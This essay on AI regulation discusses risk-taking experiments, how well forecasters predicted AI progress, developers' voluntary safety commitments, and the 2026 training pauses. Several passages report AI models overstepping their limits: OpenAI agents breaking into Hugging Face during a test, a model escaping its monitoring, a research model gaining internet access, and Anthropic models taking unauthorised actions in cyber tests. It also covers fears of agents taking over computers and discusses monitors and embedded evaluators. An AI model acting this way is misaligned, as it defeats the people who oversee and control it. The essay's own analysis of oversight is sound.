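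Competitors who are behind do not always take extra risks. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017), in *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, found no evidence of this among professional teams. In a two-person experiment by Nieken and Sliwka, in *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether the players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. When gambles do succeed or fail together, a leader can protect its position by taking the same gamble as its rival. This may apply to two AI developers that use similar methods, in which case the leader also has a reason to take risks.

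Together, these contests provide some evidence that a developer close behind the leader will cut corners, but little reason to expect this of one far behind.

### Risks to other people

The setback in the AI race fell only on the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore does not show whether players would take more or less risk if strangers bore the harm, which is the central question in the economic case for regulation.

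The closest evidence comes from an online experiment in finance by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*. It involved 805 financial professionals, most of whom invested clients' real money. Each professional saw a ranking of six people by wealth, then chose between a certain gain of $2.25 and a lottery with a 75% chance of gaining $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The two options were worth the same on average, and a higher rank earned no extra money.

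Responsibility for someone else's money did little to stop professionals who were behind from gambling. When they invested for themselves, the estimates imply that 50% of those in the top half of the ranking chose the lottery, compared with 62% of those in the bottom half. When they invested for clients and shared the clients' gains and losses, the figures were 50% and 60%. With a reminder about the client shown next to the decision, they were 56% and 64%.

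A fourth group received a flat fee of $45 however the investment turned out. The gap between the top and bottom halves of the ranking disappeared, with about 60% of each choosing the lottery. Kirchler and colleagues call this evidence tentative, because the effect of rank did not differ significantly from its effect in the otherwise identical group with shared gains and losses. Flat pay didn't make the professionals more cautious overall. Unlike the victims of a cyberattack, the clients had agreed in writing to cover any losses.

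Professionals may also care more about rank than the people who took part in the AI race. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (2018), an earlier study by the same economists, compared 657 financial professionals with 432 students. A ranking alone led professionals who were behind to take more risk, whereas students responded only when a higher rank paid more. Executives whose reputations depend on being first may therefore behave differently from online players competing for £2. A company also has lawyers who warn of lawsuits, a board that can overrule its chief executive, and investors who may want it to move faster. The experiment can't show which of these pressures would have the most influence.

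The AI race experiment also had no regulator, and no experiment with human players seems to have added a regulator or harm to outsiders to such a race. Some researchers have used language models as players instead. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to follow the rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Users who trust a developer that breaks the rules gain less or lose. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers' claims. Both games include the outsiders and regulators missing from the human experiment, but a language model's answer to a described dilemma is weak evidence of what a company would do.

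A direct test with people would need only small changes to the AI race. A setback could take money from a bystander instead of the winner, and an inspector could fine unsafe moves in some races but not in others. If players were less careful with the bystander's money than with their own, and the fines made them more careful, the experiment would support the claims that developers neglect harm to others and that rules can correct this.

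## How well AI progress has been predicted

The case for regulating now starts from the claim that AI progress is fast and hard to predict. Forecasters have done fairly well at predicting overall progress one year ahead, but badly at predicting when a model will first manage a particular task, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Most of their forecasts about the wider effects of such abilities, such as those on jobs and crime, are too recent to score.

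### The overall pace

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

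| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results came from the same improvement in language models, so the forecasters' errors on them are closer to one mistake than to four. The forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

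Forecasters did better in a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's predictions of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, so two of the starting values have a second figure in brackets.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
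| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

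The forecasters were close on most of the tests but far too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later predicted the year's progress about equally well, so the good result doesn't depend on expecting it by 2030.

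In April and May 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys, predicted the longest software task that any model could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May the evaluation group METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). More than four-fifths of the growth that experts expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

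The experts' forecasts for 2026 roughly extended the trend, but they expected progress to slow afterwards. The median expert gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that the length of coding tasks AI could reliably complete had grown in a year from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. If that length kept tripling each year from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in late 2027. The superforecasters' median answer of 2028 is closer to that date than the experts' 2030.

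Most revisions to AI forecasts have gone in the same direction, whereas they would cancel out on average if forecasters were using all the evidence they had. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that between two large surveys of experts a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Experts and superforecasters on the panel also raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that already expected very fast progress, is an exception. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made its dates only slightly earlier.

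### When a particular ability appears

The panel's forecasts have been less accurate for some individual tests. Its median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

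Mathematics produced a larger surprise. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that in 2025 the panel's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, but spreading that chance evenly over about five years gives only about 4% for the first year.

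People who knew the field well were surprised too. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had not really solved problems that require creativity. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative", and Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one result was "complete science fiction".

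djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Even so, most attempts fail. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%, and that over a third of them were not full solutions. Someone who had correctly guessed that rate would still have had trouble saying which problems would fall.

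AI models have also improved quickly on tests designed to stay hard. ARC-AGI-3 puts players in unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out the rules themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. An inspector who used only the standard setup would have underestimated the model's best score by almost 30 points.

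The UK government's AI Security Institute also underestimated how soon models would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy had stronger defences than the network Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April and, unlike that network, no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the test was still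 difficult.

Steady progress can produce sudden jumps of this kind. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. As the model steadily improves at single steps, its success rate on whole attacks stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Forecasters can therefore be right about the general pace of progress and still be wrong about the month in which a dangerous ability arrives.

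Dates for broad milestones are even vaguer. The panel's 2026 survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can outperform 90% of professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the price. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, a gap of 26 years. The experts were also predicting when most panel members will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as predicting when it will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected an earlier finding after critics pointed out a similar confusion.

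### Dangers that were slower to appear

Some AI abilities have turned out weaker than people feared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

Even if AI help doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size with two equal groups would fail to detect the difference more often than not. The models are also well over a year old. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model's good answers to written biology questions translate directly into laboratory skill.

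One forecast is hard to score. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, so Epoch AI concludes that the respondents underestimated the danger. But the rating is a company's judgement, and a company can raise it out of caution as well as in response to evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that a model would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. A developer can be right to take that precaution even if a trial later finds that the model gives novices little help.

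### Effects on the economy

Economists disagree more about what capable AI would do than about how capable AI will become. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy both unconditionally and under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

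On average, economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, including a 14% chance of rapid progress. Yet the median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year around 2030, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. Even in the rapid scenario, the median forecast for annual growth around 2050 was 3.5%.

That median comes with a great deal of uncertainty. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the economists' 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario as 1% to 7%. An economy doubles in about 70 years at 1% growth and in about 10 years at 7%. The economists' range for the share of adults working or looking for work is 45.5% to 61%, compared with about 62% today.

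Karger and colleagues then traced the smaller part of the disagreement to different beliefs about which scenario will happen, and the larger part to different beliefs about what would follow from each scenario. Better tests of AI models would therefore leave most of the dispute about growth and jobs unresolved.

The survey has weaknesses. Even its slow scenario has AI doing half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, so people who expected almost no progress had no suitable answer. The scenarios also assume that mental and physical abilities advance together, although AI has advanced much further in mathematics than robots have in housework. The survey closed before most of the jumps in AI ability in 2026, which might have changed the economists' views about the pace of progress.

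The evidence so far on AI's effect on employment is inconclusive. According to Karger and colleagues, one US study found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was not linked to whether the employer had adopted AI. Another US study found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

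### Why effects may spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers an explanation for the gap between AI's abilities and its effects. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through society. People and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology, and that takes decades. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before the benefits appeared in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, safety checks slow adoption further.

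In their September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the view as a claim about where governments have influence. They think policy should focus more on deployment and less on the speed of development, because benefits and harms arise mostly when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it.

The number of AI users seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, though adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use AI. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

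Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers seldom pay for tools they hardly use. The combined revenue of the three companies in Epoch AI's survey grew almost fivefold in 2025, to $30.4 billion. That is still only about 0.1% of the US economy, so AI could be spreading very quickly and yet be too small to affect national statistics.

The discoveries of 2026 fit the slow view so far. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, although he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them. In computer security, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the number of known software flaws had grown much faster than the number that attackers exploit.

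Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more reassuring about jobs than about cyberattacks, because slow adoption gives less protection against deliberate harm. A hospital needs training, contracts and approval before it can rely on an AI model, but a criminal attacking the hospital needs none of them. The number of exploited flaws has grown only modestly, which suggests that attackers face obstacles of their own, or that defenders are repairing flaws quickly enough. But that is weak evidence of what a few skilled people could do with a model that can break into a hardened network unaided.

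### What unpredictability supports

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments that closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma. The forecasting record doesn't remove the evidence dilemma, but it suggests using different policies for different kinds of uncertainty.

Since the overall pace is fairly predictable in the short run, lawmakers can at least plan for models much better than today's. If the length of task that AI can complete triples each year, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to models that can handle tasks nine times as long as those its drafters had in mind. Forecasters have underestimated progress more often than overestimated it, so a government that waits for experts to predict a danger will probably act late.

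Particular abilities can emerge between annual reviews, which is a reason to test models continuously. An annual review could easily miss the change from a model that never breaks into a network to one that always does. Testing is useful only if someone can act on the results, so an agency also needs the power to demand safeguards or delay a release at short notice. This supports Callander's proposal to set up such an agency early.

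The same uncertainty is an argument against detailed rules that assume a particular future. A 2025 law that assumed chatbots already turned novices into capable biologists might have restricted useful models for little benefit. One that assumed models could not do creative research would not have accounted for what they did in mathematics a year later. Some laws' fixed thresholds for computing power are already out of date. By contrast, a duty to test for biological risks would have been useful whatever the tests found.

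Officials know even less about how AI will affect jobs and growth, so they have more reason to choose policies that would help in most possible futures. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for workers and only 14% supported a government job guarantee. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose many restrictions on AI development but still want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, so the case for collecting evidence does not depend on believing that a catastrophe is near.

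Good short-term forecasters cannot settle the argument about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no relation to their estimates of existential risk. A regulator therefore can't just find the best forecasters of the past three years and adopt their estimate of the chance of extinction, and a company that was right about last year's models can't claim special trust for its confidence about the next decade.

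Broad powers also have drawbacks. Companies cannot easily plan for decisions that officials have not yet made, and an agency with wide discretion can favour some companies or overreact to a frightening demonstration. A legislature could limit that discretion by stating in advance which test results allow which measures. But models may soon solve any test that the law names, or do much better on it with a different setup. It would be safer for the law to name the danger, such as a model attacking defended networks without human help, and require the agency to publish its current test and replace that test when it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

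## What developers did with their voluntary promises

For most of the time since 2023, the main limits on frontier developers in the United States have been ones they set themselves. If companies keep such promises even when doing so hurts them, a law adds little. So far they have kept the easy promises better than the hard ones, and Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise before having to act on it. But in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work though no law required it, usually after something had gone wrong.

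### Scores on the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to guard their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, but nobody set up a way to check whether any of them complied.

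*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

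OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 of 30 (13%), and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The commitments apply more naturally to the forum's members, though, because a company that mostly builds on other companies' models has few model weights to protect.

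| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use them for | 15 |
| Share risk information with other companies | 9 |
| Share risk information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
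| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did worst on securing model weights, and eleven scored zero. The average was 17% according to the paper's abstract and the individual company scores, although another passage gives 22.9%.

The economic argument predicts this pattern. A description of a model's abilities also advertises it, so every company published one, while few documented the work that mainly protects outsiders. But a score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to publish details that could help thieves.

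The companies averaged 34% on rewards for reporting flaws, and half scored zero there too. Secrecy is a poor excuse for these low scores, since a reward only works if people know about it, so the scores are the study's best evidence of actual neglect.

Some scores are too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no images or audio passed the questions about labelling them. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and OpenAI might have published the same documents without the promise.

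### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Companies wrote their own safety frameworks, so these should contain promises they expected to keep. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under their frameworks, at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) judge the risk of their models partly by comparison with competitors' models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, such a company may decide to weaken its own.

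OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirmed what the rival had done, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change, and kept its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer. They compared their models with tools people could already get, which might include rivals' models.

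The companies reason that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a strict filter on their own model may stop very few attacks but will still take time and money.

Williams and colleagues doubt that the conditions for this usually hold. The terrorist has to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The argument is even weaker for accidents, because the harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%. A company also has to judge its rival's model from outside, and even its own model can be hard to judge. In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether its Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold.

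Clauses like these can lower standards in two ways. A single careless company can set the standard for everyone, as the others relax their safeguards to keep up. Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose, hypothetically, that companies take turns releasing models, and each new model is 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. After ten releases, the risk is 63% higher, although no single decision looked reckless. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would prevent this gradual decline, but it would still let OpenAI fall almost to the level of the least careful company.

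Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also point out that a company that installs a safeguard and later removes it can hardly tell a court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Liability may therefore discourage some companies from using these clauses.

Some of the clauses have changed. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed a line that made its adoption of safeguards depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but kept the option of weaker security when comparable public models have weaker security. OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework. Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026 with a policy that depends much more openly on what rivals do.

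### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception into the competitor clause that Williams and colleagues later examined. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many people still took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

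Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, no longer includes the promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

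Anthropic had also hoped that seeing a model cross a threshold would persuade governments to act. Instead, it wrote, governments had acted slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND says a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

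Williams and Freund report a further reason. Under the old policy, a company might have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work if it admitted that its model had crossed a threshold, so it had an incentive not to admit it. The same problem would arise under any law that let developers run and interpret their own tests.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It will adopt many of the stronger measures only if other companies do so or it has a clear lead. It will also try to match any rival's safeguard that works better and is no more expensive. Every three to six months, it will publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It has also set public,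 nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic credits the old policy with several successes. The company developed better filters against requests for help with weapons because the policy required them, and it began using the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. California, New York and the EU later began requiring frameworks of this general kind. If Anthropic is right that it influenced those laws, the policy's most lasting effect came through regulation.

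The critics disagree about how much the change matters. Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to it because they think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected the company to pause and preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding new reports, and that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race that they say leaves them no choice. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he argued that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their promises into law.

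Williams and Freund also replied that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so in his essays, which makes the company's explanation more believable but doesn't make the promise more useful. Anthropic met the requirements it could manage alone and withdrew the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it might have meant falling behind, so a legislator who relied on the 2023 policy would have lost its protection when it began to matter.

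The policy also did not always cover the right dangers. Version 3.0 dropped its references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as an ability under assessment. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. The company had restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April because of this danger, but not because its main safety policy required it.

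### Pauses and delays in 2026

The best evidence that developers can restrain themselves comes from the second half of 2026. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that attack as a sign of growing risk, along with early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

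OpenAI then paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also required new monitoring for its most capable models, which increases the computing they need by about 20%. The monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If he is right, OpenAI resembled the overoptimistic developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model more than one that knowingly leaves the risk to others.

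Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 1 September. After the incidents it had revealed in July, it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that most of the training had since resumed under new safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), these include a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

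OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

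| Company | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | About two weeks in August | Hugging Face attack, alarming cyber tests |
| Anthropic | Cyber tests and some risky training | Up to several weeks, with some training still paused in September | Three incidents during cyber tests |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model gained limited internet access |
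| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a later model released in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to the company |

Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case because the company says no incident prompted it. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore waited, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The delay is close to what Anthropic had promised in 2023, and it came nine months after the company withdrew that promise.

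Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project modelled it as pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

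These two judgements are compatible. A delay can lose a company customers but barely slow the industry, because the company's rivals keep going. The estimate of two to three days comes from a model with wide uncertainty, built by a group that wants a much longer pause. But even if it is ten times too low, the delay gives society less than an extra month.

Anthropic's other new measure may have more effect. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted this rule only as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress that the AI Futures Project expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

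It's hard to know how much the companies gave up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause of training and evaluation as competitively costly. But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power can use some of the computers freed by a pause for other work. OpenAI's safety record that summer is also in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company says the team still exists.

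### Amodei's two essays and Karpf's reply

Amodei had called for slower development in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that gives two reasons for his change of mind. He writes that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack and feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

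He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from models too weak to show it. Today's models do show it, so he expects an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk. This agrees with the economic models in which a later pause produces more useful knowledge, though it also justifies what Anthropic did in the meantime.

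The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where these raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

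The second essay, published on 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for legislation. It keeps the outside testing and the power to block releases that Amodei had proposed in June, and extends that power to dangerous training. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators and assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

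*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants such a law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants to keep existing liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone.

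Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already criticized the plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and that the threat of heavy fines makes their work effective. In Karpf's view, a monitor that a company invites in and can dismiss is more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

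Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that if evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work, many will apply for jobs at the company they are meant to watch. If they earn as much as the company's staff, the money may come from its investors.

Karpf's criticism of voluntary monitoring is strong, since Anthropic had withdrawn a more prominent promise seven months earlier. It is less fair to Amodei's proposal as a whole. In the first essay, Amodei already asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier developers, and in the second he asks for a law that could block training. Such a law would not by itself answer Karpf's question about pay. A government could answer it by choosing the evaluators itself, charging the companies a fee to pay them, and limiting how soon evaluators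 can take a job with a developer.

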